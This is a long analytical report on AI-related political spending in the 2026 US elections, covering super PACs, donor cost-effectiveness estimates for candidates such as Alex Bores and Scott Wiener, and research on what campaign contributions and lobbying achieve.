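- After it, 1 percent said AI drove their vote, the lowest of any option offered by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, according to Mills.

Reason points out that the 3 percent figure may be misleadingly low, because voters worry that data centers raise electricity prices and many named the cost of living as their top issue. That is a fair objection, but the exit poll has little to do with AI safety. Reason and CBS News both describe its question as being about AI data centers, and a voter who is angry about electricity bills may have no opinion on whether developers should test frontier models for catastrophic risks.

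Polling offers some evidence of wider support for regulation. When Cygnal asked voters which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. A Democrat could reasonably conclude that regulating AI would be popular, even if few people voted on that issue.

### Effects on legislators

Super PACs can also influence legislators who never face their ads. After the primaries, people on the safety side said Leading the Future had lost this power. Nathan Calvin, vice president of Encode AI, said in comments the group republished that the network had entered the Bores race as "a genuinely frightening force" but that politicians no longer seemed very afraid of it. Brad Carson of Public First called Bores's loss a "tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory" because it had shown how much safety donors could raise.

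Carson is right about the fundraising. Safety groups outspent the industry's groups, which few people would have expected in 2025. It is harder to say whether this made legislators braver. Bores still lost, and a legislator considering sponsoring an AI bill might reasonably worry more about losing than about whether friendly groups would spend $19 million on the campaign.

Hashim also expects Congress to fear industry PACs less after November. Some Democrats did sound confident. Representative Greg Casar described the election as an "early tremor" before a larger earthquake over AI, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). But Casar leads the House's progressive caucus and his party had just won both houses, so it is difficult to credit super PACs for his confidence. Legislators who had avoided AI and then sponsored a bill on it would be better evidence.

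Leading the Future says it is committed to several elections and that 2028 "will show who actually cares". It has about $20 million left, so it is still a real threat. OpenAI's president is one of its largest donors, but according to Stan, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Effects on the debate

Advertising by Public First and Leading the Future probably did little to make voters think about AI. The two groups spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but Curi found that their television and digital advertisements largely avoided the subject. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together campaigned on AI, but with much less money.

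*A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis that found Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both became more skeptical of data centers before the election. According to Mills, a Democratic campaign adviser interpreted their shift as a sign of public resistance but had not seen either governor's polling.

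These messages may not have won many votes. Reason cites an analyst who found that Democrats whose ads emphasized data centers tended to do worse than other Democrats. It suggests the issue stopped helping them once Republicans turned against data centers too. Democrats may also have used the message more in difficult districts, where they would have done worse anyway.

The Bores race is the best example of money raising the issue's profile. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). He has an obvious reason to think his campaign achieved something, but the fight between AI donors did dominate national coverage of the primary, and the winner, Micah Lasher, mentioned the AI companies in his victory speech. Both networks paid for this effect because it came from the fight between them, although Leading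 the Future presumably didn't want it.

Guardrails Alliance's own test was whether candidates backed by AI money lost and whether people saw the money as a central reason for their losses. Several of these candidates lost, but the polls above don't show that voters blamed the money.

### What a fair test would need

For a better scorecard, each group would publish its targets, its goal in each race, and an independent forecast of the result before the election. Afterward, anyone could compare the group's candidates with similar ones in the same party who got no AI money. A Republican who lost by three points when similar Republicans lost by six would count as a partial success.

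Even this comparison would miss effects of a realistic size. Suppose $600,000 adds 0.4 percentage points to a House candidate's vote share, and results typically differ from forecasts by four points for other reasons. To detect the effect reliably, a group that chose its races at random would need about 1,600 races where it spent money and 1,600 where it didn't, but the House has only 435 seats.

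Groups could learn more by experimenting within races. They could randomly choose which voters get their mail or which areas see their ads first, then survey both sets of voters. This would show whether messages about AI work better than the messages about immigration or drug costs that some groups used in 2026.

To test deterrence, researchers would need to list the legislators who have not taken a position on AI regulation, and note which bills they sponsor, before a network announces its targets. They could then check whether legislators who face a credible threat of spending become less likely to support regulation than similar legislators who face none, and whether a promise of help from the other side cancels the effect.

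## Estimating what a gift to a candidate achieves

A donor deciding before a primary can't wait for tests like these and has to rely on an estimate that involves a lot of guesswork. Eric Neyman, who has written about political donations for several years, published one on October 20, 2025, the day Alex Bores entered the race for Congress. Neyman estimated how many votes a gift adds, how much those votes raise the chance of winning, how much a win improves AI policy, and how much better policy lowers the risk of catastrophe.

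Neyman gave Bores a 20 percent chance of winning. He estimated that an extra $85,000 on launch day would raise that chance by one percentage point, and he thought the true figure was as likely to be between $40,000 and $170,000 as outside that range. He estimated that the same increase would cost $105,000 later in 2025.

### From dollars to a chance of winning

The district is so Democratic that the primary decides who gets the seat. Neyman expected about 90,000 primary votes and calculated the price of a percentage point in five steps:

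1. An extra $300 of campaign spending wins one extra vote, so $300,000 wins 1,000 votes.
2. There is a 1.6 percent chance that Bores loses by fewer than 1,000 votes, which is when 1,000 extra votes would change the result.
3. So $300,000 adds 1.6 percentage points to his chance of winning, or about $190,000 per point.
4. Launch-day money is worth 2.5 times as much as money given in 2026, because a large early total attracts endorsements. That lowers the price to about $75,000. Money given later in 2025 is worth twice as much, which makes the price $95,000.
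5. If Bores raises a lot, the industry's super PAC may spend more against him. This makes gifts about 10 percent less effective, so the prices rise to roughly $85,000 and $105,000.

A rough calculation supports the 1.6 percent. Suppose the winner's margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 points, so the chance that it is under one point is 1 in 30. If Bores then has a two-thirds chance of being in the top two, and an even chance of losing from there, the chance that he loses by less than a point is 1 in 90, or 1.1 percent. Neyman's simulation of the candidates' vote shares gave 1.45 percent, which he raised to 1.6 percent because 1,000 votes is slightly more than one percent of 90,000.

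The estimate of $300 per vote is much less reliable. Neyman started from $100, based on intuition and numbers he had heard experts mention casually, and tripled it because the district is wealthy and New York advertising is expensive. He told readers not to trust the estimate very much. It is near the low end of the $275 to $970 range that the experimental evidence suggests for a crowded primary.

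Another donor rebuilt the model with a range for most inputs and got a 50 percent interval of $36,000 to $380,000. The donor thought the structure was sound but the early-money bonus and the super PAC discount were made up. The cost per vote was by far the largest source of uncertainty.

### From a seat in Congress to lower risk

Neyman estimated that electing Bores would cut existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, by 1 in 5,000. That is the product of four guesses:

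- The risk is 5 percentage points lower if the US government's decisions on AI are generally wise than if they are generally unwise.
- Congress accounts for 10 percent of the government's influence.
- Bores would make Congress 2 percent better on AI.
- His total effect would be twice that, because he might later hold a more powerful job, such as a cabinet post.

Multiplying 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 2 gives 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000.

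At $85,000 per percentage point of win probability, donors spend an average of $8.5 million for each additional win. Each win would cut existential risk by 0.02 percentage points, so a cut of 0.01 points costs $4.25 million. One commenter had seen $100 million per 0.01 points used as the threshold for a good bet, and by that standard donating to Bores looks like a bargain. A single $7,000 gift would reduce the risk by about 1 in 6 million.

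### More skeptical numbers

The simplest skeptical adjustment to the estimate removes the early-money bonus and the super PAC discount, leaving the $190,000 per point from step 3. A commenter checked this figure against the $2.4 million that the median new House member raised in 2023 and 2024. At that rate, the sum would buy about 13 points, which the commenter found basically reasonable.

Another reader used a prediction market to estimate the cost of raising Bores's chance of winning. Bores had raised $1.2 million at the start, and a month after the launch his chance on the market was 10.5 percent, so the reader estimated about $120,000 per percentage point. The estimate assumes that Bores would have had no chance without the money. Comparing the market's 10.5 percent with Neyman's 20 percent is more useful, because an optimistic view of the candidate can also make a close finish look too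 likely.

The guesses about Congress are more doubtful. Bores would have been one of 535 members, and an equal share of Congress's influence is about 0.2 percent, not 2 percent. The table shows how the cost changes under different assumptions.

| Assumptions | Cost per point of winning chance | Risk reduced by a win | Cost per 0.01 point of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman's launch-day estimate | $85,000 | 1 in 5,000 | $4.25 million |
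| No early-money bonus | $190,000 | 1 in 5,000 | $9.5 million |
| No bonus, and the rival would do half as much good | $190,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $19 million |
| No bonus, and each vote costs $970 | $610,000 | 1 in 5,000 | $30 million |
| As above, with an average member's influence, no later job, and a rival who does half as much | $610,000 | 1 in 200,000 | $1.2 billion |

From the first row to the last, the price of a percentage point rises about sevenfold, while the value of a win falls 40-fold. A donor who wants a better estimate should therefore spend more time on what the candidate would do in office than on the cost of a vote.

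### The second $3,500

Neyman advised donors to give $7,000, even though half of it was general-election money that the campaign would normally refund if Bores lost the primary. With an 80 percent chance of a refund, the expected cost of the second $3,500 was $700.

The campaign could still count the second $3,500 in the fundraising totals it showed to unions and politicians. Neyman thought this signal accounted for 50 to 60 percent of an early gift's value. By that estimate, the second $3,500 would do at least half as much good as the first for a fifth of the expected cost.

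Donations stop working as a signal once nobody will see the fundraising total in time. The last quarterly reporting period before the June primary ended on March 31, 2026, and in April Neyman cut his recommendation to $3,500. In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, he explained that the second $3,500 no longer had much signaling value.

The argument is also weaker for a front-runner. If a candidate has an 80 percent chance of winning the primary, the second $3,500 has an expected cost of $2,800 and may pay for a general election whose result was already clear.

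Under California's primary system, Scott Wiener could advance and still face a serious opponent in November. Donors were therefore less likely to get the second half of their gift back, but that money could help him win votes in a contested election. Neyman still recommended giving Wiener $7,000.

Refunds can also be slow. One donor reported waiting about nine months after a candidate lost a primary.

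### What Bores's loss shows

Neyman's estimate of $85,000 for each percentage point added to Bores's chance of winning applied to the next small gift, given the modest spending he expected at the time. He warned in October that $8.5 million would not guarantee a win. Outside groups spent more than $18 million supporting Bores, which at the same rate would have raised his chance of winning by more than 200 percentage points, an impossible result.

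Even a rough comparison has to correct for the type of money and for the other side's spending. Neyman valued super PAC money at about a quarter of early campaign money, which raises the price to $340,000 per point. Subtracting the attacks on Bores and Michael Bloomberg's money for Micah Lasher from the total in AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* leaves Bores about $1.1 million ahead, worth roughly three points. Spending on the two sides doesn't cancel out dollar for dollar, but the calculation shows how a candidate with $18 million of support could lose.

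Neyman's April update already included a much higher price. He now thought $3,500 would win about five votes instead of 12, and would raise Bores's chance of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points. That is just under $350,000 per point, about four times the launch-day price. Three things had changed:

- Early money no longer had its signaling bonus, which made a gift 2 to 2.5 times less valuable.
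- Heavy spending by the campaign and outside groups, along with Neyman's lower opinion of campaign money in general, made it another 2.5 times less valuable.
- The race had stayed close, which made a gift about 1.5 times more valuable.

The first version of *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* obscured this in a footnote, which described the new estimate as slightly larger than the old one until a reader pointed out in the comments that October's price implied 0.04 points per $3,500.

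Donors faced the same problem in 2022, when Carrick Flynn lost an Oregon House primary despite about $13 million in support, a sum that commenters debate in *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn*. One early donor wrote in *Choosing causes re Flynn for Oregon* that they might not have given if they had known a PAC would spend millions. An estimate made on launch day needs to account for the chance that a much bigger donor will arrive later.

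Bores's loss is very weak evidence about whether 20 percent was a good forecast of his chance of winning. That forecast implied an 80 percent chance of losing, and the prediction market implied about 90 percent, so a loss was almost equally likely under both.

The vote shares are a little more informative. In October Neyman guessed that Lasher would get 35 percent and Bores 25 percent. According to AInauten, Lasher got 39.1 percent and Bores 35 percent, so Bores did 10 points better than Neyman had guessed, although with far more help.

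The result also does not show what one gift achieved, because it would look much the same whether $3,500 had added 12 votes, five or none. Bores lost by about 3,700 votes out of 90,000, and closing that gap would have cost another $2.6 million at April's price of $700 per vote. No single donor's $3,500 could have closed it, but Neyman had estimated only a 1.6 percent chance of a loss within 1,000 votes.

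The campaign raises a question about the super PAC discount. Neyman thought in April that Leading the Future's attacks had improved Bores's chances by getting him favorable coverage. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash brought him close to winning. If they are right, provoking the super PAC was a benefit of giving, and the estimate should have been raised instead of discounted by 10 percent. But both men were on Bores's side of the dispute, and his supporters' advertising would have raised his profile anyway.

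### What one House member can change

Neyman thought that Bores, if elected, could add money for AI safety to large spending bills, improve the wording of other members' AI bills, and sponsor a major safety bill if the political climate changed. He thought a member of Congress who prioritized AI safety could plausibly get $1 billion for it into a budget. He estimated that electing Bores would produce about $50 million a year in extra funding for technical research on catastrophic risks.

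Bores told Tech Brew (2025) that Congress most lacked people with both a background in the field and the willingness to push through difficult bills. He has a master's degree in computer science and had already passed a difficult bill. A member like that could have far more than an average share of influence on a technical subject that few colleagues understand, and Neyman's 2 percent requires about ten times the average share.

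That is possible but optimistic for a new member. Party leaders and committee chairs decide which bills get a vote, and AI legislation would still need approval from the Senate and the president. Democrats did win the House, which Neyman could not have known in October, so Bores would have been in the majority. But Wiener and Manny Rutinel also won, and a third author of state AI bills probably adds less than the first.

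The estimate also does not explicitly subtract what Micah Lasher would do. His campaign's *Platform and Policies* covered 12 subjects and had no section on AI, which suggests that AI was not one of his priorities. But he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and after winning he promised to pursue the same regulation as Bores. If he does half as much as Bores would have done, the value of a Bores win falls to 1 in 10,000, and if he does 80 percent as much, it falls to 1 in 25,000.

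Some people thought Lasher was the better choice. *The AI Safety War in My Back Yard*, an opinion article in Dollars & Sense, defended legislation by Lasher that Bores had questioned, and argued that electing Bores would put "one more big tech booster in Congress." A commenter who wanted governments to halt frontier AI worried that Bores's statements about innovation and winning the AI race meant he would oppose a ban. A donor who also wants a halt might value Bores's election much less than Neyman did.

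A state legislator who can pass bills in Albany or Sacramento may achieve less in Washington as one of 435 House members, at least for the first few years. State legislatures passed the RAISE Act and SB 53, while Congress has struggled to agree on any AI law.

### The estimate for Wiener

Neyman left out this downside when he assessed Wiener's campaign, two days after assessing Bores's. He later added a note saying that Wiener could otherwise have spent two more years in the State Senate. But he thought a benefit he had also left out almost canceled this out, because if Wiener lost, his stronger ties with AI safety advocates would still be useful in the State Senate.

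He estimated that a launch-day gift to Wiener was worth 75 percent as much as one to Bores. Most of that, 58 percentage points, came from the chance of getting Wiener elected:

1. There was a 60 percent chance that Nancy Pelosi would retire. If she did, money would improve Wiener's chances 90 percent as much as it improved Bores's, and 30 percent as much if she stayed. The average is 66 percent.
2. Electing Wiener was worth 87.5 percent as much as electing Bores. Neyman expected Wiener to give AI less attention but thought he was more likely to reach higher office.
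3. Multiplying 66 percent by 87.5 percent gives 58 percent.

Another 11 points came from showing Wiener that people would support him after his fight over SB 1047, and 6 came from the chance that a strong start would encourage Pelosi to retire.

The result depended heavily on the 60 percent figure, which Neyman admitted was a guess. If he had been certain that Pelosi would retire, as she announced two weeks later, he would have rated a gift to Wiener 97 percent as good as one to Bores.

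Wiener's easy win is no better as evidence for Neyman's method than Bores's loss is as evidence against it.

### Are candidates five times as good as 501(c)(4)s?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises AI safety donors, made the fivefold claim in a comment on *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* on October 1, 2025. He wrote that some opportunities to give to politicians and PACs seemed five times as impactful as the best 501(c)(4)s. He did not name the politicians or show a calculation, and neither Bores nor Wiener had announced his candidacy yet. He offered to advise people who wanted to give at least $20,000.

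One way to judge the claim is to convert it into years of a lobbyist's work. The $8.5 million in Neyman's launch-day estimate would pay a lobbyist $200,000 a year for about 42 years. If gifts to Bores were five times as good, electing him would be worth more than 200 years of that work.

Bores was running for a safe seat and might have held it for 20 years. The claim implies that he would do as much good as about ten good lobbyists working that whole time, which is at least plausible. If he served only one two-year term, he would have to do as much good as more than 100 lobbyists, which is hard to believe.

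Neyman's own comparisons point to a smaller advantage. In October he rated giving to Bores two to three times better than the next-best option, efforts to build relationships with members of Congress, which resemble what lobbying groups do. In December he wrote that gifts to Bores were about 25 times as good as gifts to standard AI safety charities, or about 10 times for donors who care only about preventing an AI takeover. The December figures compare candidates with 501(c)(3)s, so they don't confirm Stein-Perlman's.

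The advantage can also disappear within months. Neyman expected gifts to Bores to lose almost half their value after December 31, because the public would not see January donations until April. If a launch-day gift was five times as good as a gift to a 501(c)(4), a gift at April's price of $350,000 per point was only about 1.2 times as good. (Neyman thought by then that a win would be worth more than he had first estimated, which would offset some of the decline.)

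The fivefold figure is therefore best treated as a high estimate for an unusually good opportunity, such as an early gift to a committed candidate whose main rival has little interest in AI. It is a poor guide to what a gift to the average candidate who supports AI safeguards achieves, and donors cannot check the private recommendations behind it.

### A calculation for other races

A donor can reuse Neyman's method without estimating existential risk. The example below is an early gift to a candidate with a reasonable chance of winning an open House primary in a safe district.

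1. **Find the usual turnout.** If 60,000 people vote, 1,000 votes is about 1.7 percentage points.
2. **Estimate the chance of a narrow loss.** If the margin could be anything up to 30 points, there is a 5.6 percent chance that it is under 1,000 votes. Multiply by the chance that the candidate finishes in the top two, say 60 percent, and then by one half. The result is 1.7 percent.
3. **Choose a price per vote.** At $400, 1,000 votes cost $400,000. Use $700 or more if outside groups are already spending millions.
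4. **Divide the cost by the chance.** $400,000 for about 1.7 points is roughly $240,000 per point.
5. **Adjust for timing.** If the candidate still has to prove that the campaign is serious and another fundraising report is due before the primary, halve the price to $120,000. Otherwise leave it alone.
6. **Convert it into lobbying.** A hundred points at $120,000 each is $12 million, or 60 years of a lobbyist's work at $200,000 a year.
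7. **Subtract what would happen anyway.** If the rival would do half as much good on AI, the candidate's whole career in Congress has to be worth 120 years of lobbying. Raise that further if the candidate would leave a useful state office.
8. **Repeat with worse numbers.** Doubling the price per vote and removing the early bonus raises the requirement to 480 years.

A donor who would still choose the candidate at 480 years has a strong case for giving. If the candidate looks better than a lobbying group only at 120 years, the choice depends on guesses that nobody can check before the election, and possible harm to the donor's career could easily reverse it.

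Donors can also compare money with their own time. Neyman guessed in April that a volunteer needed five to ten hours of phone calls or canvassing to win Bores one vote, but only about an hour of talking to people they already knew in the district. By that estimate, five hours of such conversations would have won as many votes as a $3,500 gift.

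## What contributions and lobbying do to policy

Comparing a House seat with years of a lobbyist's work makes sense only if lobbying changes policy. Political money seems to buy meetings more reliably than laws, and lobbyists succeed much more often at protecting existing policy than at changing it.

### Why so little money goes into politics

In 2003 Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder asked why companies don't spend far more on politics if money buys policy. Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* reports that congressional campaigns spent $3.7 billion in the 2012 elections. The federal government spent about $3.5 trillion that year. A company that could reliably turn campaign gifts into contracts or tax breaks would keep giving until additional gifts were no longer profitable.

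Ansolabehere and his co-authors argued that most campaign giving is a kind of consumption. Individuals supply most campaign money, usually in small amounts, because they like taking part or want to support a cause. They don't expect a law in return, so the sums need not match what laws are worth.

In the same paper, Kalla and Broockman report that more than three quarters of earlier research on what contributions achieve was inconclusive or found the opposite of the expected effect. They also cite a later review that disagrees.

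They give two reasons why real effects might not show up. Donors may give most to legislators whose support is in doubt, so the money could be winning votes even though recipients still look less supportive than colleagues who got nothing. Legislators may also respond to money that nobody has given yet, which is how Fairshake's threats are supposed to work.

The consumption theory fits small gifts better than lobbying, since few people hire lobbyists for enjoyment. AI safety donors are unusual because most expect no personal profit but still try to estimate results as an investor would.

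### What donors get from congressional offices

Kalla and Broockman ran the first randomized experiment on whether donors get better access. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group, asked the offices of 191 House members for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. The representatives all belonged to one party and had not cosponsored the bill. In each district, about a dozen CREDO members who had given to political campaigns agreed to attend.

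The researchers sorted similar offices into groups of three. In each group, one randomly chosen office got an email describing the visitors as local campaign donors, and the other two got an email calling them local constituents. Neither version said whom the visitors had supported or how much they had given.

| Who agreed to meet the group | Offices told "constituents" | Offices told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
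| The House member | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official, including the legislative director | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The word "donors" had little effect on whether the group got a meeting, but a large effect on who came. About 8 of the 64 offices in the donor group offered a meeting with the member or chief of staff, compared with 3 of the other 127. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006), but with so few offices, the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The evidence of a gap is weaker for meetings with members alone (p = 0.07).

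The experiment could not show whether meetings changed votes, because Congress never voted on the bill. Nine members cosponsored it during the experiment, the same share of each group, and some of them came from offices that had ignored the emails. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices* argues that access can still matter later, because it lets a group influence how legislators draft a bill and revise it in committee. However, none of the draft bills that the Center for AI Policy helped edit became law.

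Another experiment found that municipalities in five states gave donors no advantage when handling requests for public records (Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*). The two results are compatible, since officials must by law answer a records request but can choose whom to meet.

All of CREDO's visitors lived in the members' districts, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much access a San Francisco engineer would get by giving to a Colorado candidate. An AI safety group could copy the tactic more closely by finding supporters in a member's district who have given to campaigns. Even small donors might help, because the emails didn't include donation amounts.

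### What companies gain when their candidates win

If contributions bought favors, a company should become more valuable when a candidate it supported wins. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch tested this with data on nearly 3,000 firms and 19,000 elections over more than three decades. They compared firms whose candidates barely won with firms whose candidates barely lost, according to their summary for the Cato Institute. Luck decides many such races, so the two groups of firms should otherwise be similar.

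The firms' stock returns after the election were almost identical. Using betting markets to follow changes in Senate candidates' chances during a campaign gave the same result. The findings rule out an average gain above 0.3 percent of a firm's value.

For a company worth $10 billion, that 0.3 percent limit is $30 million, far more than a PAC can give a candidate. The study therefore rules out large average effects on company value, but it doesn't rule out small favors worth more than a $5,000 contribution.

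*Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (Akey 2013) found much larger gains. After close special elections, firms that had backed the winner did better than firms that had backed the loser by 1.7 to 6.8 percent of their stock market value. Special elections happen at unusual times, which makes their effects easier to separate from other news. But they are rare, so a few firms or races can strongly influence the result, and the larger study is a better guide to the effect of the average gift.

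Two studies of changes in the law suggest that investors care more about lobbying than about contributions. *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* found that decisions affecting hundreds of millions of dollars of corporate giving had no apparent effect on the firms' stock prices. *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms* found that the stocks of firms that lobby heavily fell by 0.7 to 1.4 percent around the time a 2007 law restricting lobbying passed. Other news about those firms could explain part of such a small drop.

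### Lobbying and the status quo

Famous victories are a poor sample of lobbying campaigns because few people write about the ones that failed. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues avoided this problem in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2008) by asking Washington lobbyists about the last issue they had worked on. They followed the resulting almost random sample of 98 issues for about four years from 1999.

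Policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, or on 58 after four. It changed significantly on 27 of the other 40 issues and modestly on 13.

Baumgartner (2008), in *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington*, reports that the side that spent more on lobbying got its way on 52 percent of issues, and the side that gave more to campaigns on 50 percent. Sides with more high-level government allies won 78 percent of the time, but that figure covers only 23 issues, and a different test in the book manuscript showed no consistent benefit from such allies.

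One explanation is that spending by one side prompts spending by the other. One side had far more resources than the other on only 19 of the 98 issues. Rich and poor groups also often work together, as when telephone companies recruited consumer groups to help fight a tax on phone calls.

Baumgartner also argues that existing policy already reflects who is powerful. He expresses this in two equations, where E stands for chance:

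- Policy = Power + E
- Change in policy = Change in power + E

The balance of power hardly shifts in two years, so policy changes in that time should look random. A wealthy industry may lose half of its current fights and still benefit from rules it won decades ago.

This argument applies less well to AI. Most AI rules are new or don't exist yet, and both companies and safety groups have built up their lobbying quickly. In the second equation, power is changing, so money could matter more than it did on the issues Baumgartner studied.

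The researchers found that resources did help somewhat when they compared each side with its opponents and allowed for other factors. The table shows their estimates of each side's chance of success after two years.

| Situation | Defending current policy | Seeking change |
|---|---|---|
| Far fewer resources than opponents (20th percentile) | 76% | 17% |
| Far more resources than opponents (80th percentile) | 94% | 32% |
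| White House not actively opposed | 88% | 24% |
| White House actively opposed | 29% | 6% |

Opposition from the White House mattered much more than resources. After four years, the benefit of resources had weakened for groups defending existing policy and disappeared for those seeking to change it.

### Small effects that can still pay

*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) estimates the effect of lobbying in the Congress of 2007 and 2008. It tracks 538 energy policies, only 45 of which passed. It follows policies instead of whole bills because lawmakers often move a proposal from one bill to another. A solar tax credit, for example, failed as part of an energy bill but became law in the bank bailout.

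On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of passing by 0.05 percentage points. A group with no opponents would have to spend at least $3 million to raise the chance by 1.2 points. But the average policy was worth over $500 million to a lobbying group, so 1.2 points were worth about $6 million. Kang estimates an average return of 137 to 152 percent.

Disclosure reports don't show how much a group spends on each policy. Kang estimated these amounts with a model in which groups spend until another dollar would return less than it cost. The accuracy of the estimated return therefore depends on how well energy companies judge what their lobbying achieves.

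The small estimated effect may also leave out some of lobbying's influence. In *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment*, Kang notes that lobbyists may shape which proposals Congress considers, and that their presence may keep some off the agenda. An AI bill that no legislator introduces would not appear in data like these.

Clients pay lobbyists partly for their personal connections. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that when a senator left office, the revenue generated by lobbyists who had once worked for that senator fell by 24 percent. The drop was immediate and long-lasting. The lobbyists' general knowledge of Congress had not changed, so clients must have been paying partly for access to that senator.

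The drop shows what clients value, but not what the lobbyists achieved. Even so, a safety group that pays a former staffer a high salary mainly to reach one senator should check when that senator is up for reelection.

### The 22,000 percent return

In 2004, Congress let companies bring foreign profits back to the United States for one year at a much lower tax rate. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) calculated that companies saved more than $220 for every dollar they spent lobbying for this tax holiday, a return of 22,000 percent. The drugmaker Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and saved more than $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009).

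Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, object that the $220 figure divides total tax savings by total lobbying spending. That credits lobbying with the entire tax break and treats every dollar as equally useful. They estimated instead that a company saved about $32 more for each extra dollar it spent on lobbying, roughly a seventh of the $220 figure.

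Even $32 is probably too high. Chen and colleagues say their method gives an upper bound, because it leaves out money that companies had spent on the issue in earlier years. The circumstances were also unusually favorable. Congress was repealing an illegal export subsidy, which freed about $50 billion that lobbyists could seek for other tax breaks.

Both studies also examined only a campaign that succeeded. If ten coalitions each spend $10 million on equally valuable tax breaks and one wins, the winner's return is ten times the average. Mazza told The Christian Science Monitor that nobody knows whether the return was typical, since the benefits of lobbying are usually impossible to measure. This evidence therefore gives a safety donor no good reason to expect a dollar of lobbying to produce anything like $220 of public benefit.

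### Is it easier to defend state laws?

The groups protecting SB 53 and the RAISE Act from federal preemption are defending the status quo, which Baumgartner's results suggest is easier than changing it. Even defenders with few resources kept the existing policy 76 percent of the time, while well-funded groups seeking change succeeded 32 percent of the time. Two attempts at preemption failed in 2025, which fits this pattern.

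Moving from few resources to many raised defenders' chances by 18 points and challengers' by a similar 15, so an extra dollar doesn't necessarily do more good in defense. A donor choosing between protecting SB 53 and promoting a new federal law should therefore think mostly about how much each law would reduce risk.

The White House is the biggest threat to groups defending existing laws. It sought change on 12 of the 98 issues, and policy changed significantly on seven of those within two years. If the president pushed hard for preemption, the state laws could become more likely to be overridden than to survive, however well funded their defenders were. A safety group with a good contact in the administration may therefore be more useful than one with a larger budget.

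The study covers federal policy, but a state can also weaken its own law, as Colorado did. Donors who want to protect state laws may need to pay for lobbyists in Sacramento and Albany as well as Washington.

Preserving existing law also becomes less valuable if the technology keeps changing. A successful defense of SB 53 keeps disclosure rules that legislators wrote in 2025, even if the models of 2028 need mandatory testing. Safety groups that want mandatory testing are trying to change the status quo, and most groups that try to do so fail.

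### Small sums and silent opponents

A small budget should go further when nobody is lobbying on the other side, though the gain may be modest. Kang found that competing lobbies canceled out 20 percent of lobbying's direct effects. If that holds for an average dollar, the dollar would have 25 percent more effect without opponents.

Even with a large advantage in resources, groups seeking change in Baumgartner's sample failed more often than they succeeded. They had such an advantage on only 12 issues, and policy changed on five of them, which is better than the usual record.

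A lack of opposition to a bill can also be a bad sign. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that defenders of existing policy may not mobilize until a proposal has some chance of passing. An AI bill with no opponents may be a neglected opportunity for a donor, or it may be one that the industry expects to die in committee. One way to tell is to ask whether a committee chair or an agency official is actively working on it.

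A small lobbying budget is probably best spent on technical requests. Asking for more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or for a clearer definition of a safety incident, should provoke less opposition than asking for a licensing system. Publicity for such a request may also attract opponents, so lobbying quietly can make sense.

### Private gains and public benefits

Most of this research concerns companies seeking money for themselves, and none of it covers the recent surge in AI lobbying. Kang left environmental groups out of the model because they were not major lobbyists on energy, so the estimated returns apply only to industry.

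In Baumgartner's sample, citizen groups spent less than a fifth as much on lobbying as the average company or trade association, and had fewer than half as many high-level government allies. Yet when businesses alone faced coalitions of citizen groups and unions or professional associations, business won on nine issues and the coalitions on seven. Sixteen issues are too few to be conclusive, but they don't suggest that public-interest groups are hopelessly outmatched.

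Climate policy is a less encouraging comparison but a closer one, because Congress was considering costly new rules for a powerful industry. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports that companies that expected to lose money from the 2009 climate bill lobbied significantly more effectively than those that expected to gain. If AI companies expect safety rules to be expensive, their lobbying may also be more effective per dollar than lobbying in favor of the rules.

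The financial returns in these studies don't apply to a public good, because the benefits go to everyone. Suppose an AI safety law would be worth $10 billion to Americans, and a group could raise its chance of passing by 1.2 percentage points for $3 million. That increase would be worth $120 million, or 40 times its cost, but each American's share would be about 35 cents, so nobody would pay for it out of self-interest. A donor who counts the benefit to other people could reasonably pay for it, even though the money would almost certainly not change whether the law passed.

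Kang's estimate also allows a rough comparison between lobbying and electing a candidate. At Neyman's launch-day price, raising Alex Bores's chance of winning by 100 percentage points would have cost $8.5 million. Spent on lobbying for one policy, the same money would raise its chance of passing by at most 3.4 points, assuming each extra dollar worked as well as the last. Electing Bores would then have been the better choice if his time in Congress raised the chance of one equally important law passing by more than 3.4 points. At Neyman's April price of about $35 million, that threshold would have been about 14 points.

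## Who can see a political gift

Anyone can look up most large gifts to federal candidates online, along with the donor's name and employer. There is usually no public record of who gave money to a 501(c)(4) to pay its lobbyists. A 501(c)(4) can also give to super PACs, so money from undisclosed donors also reaches elections.

### What the FEC publishes

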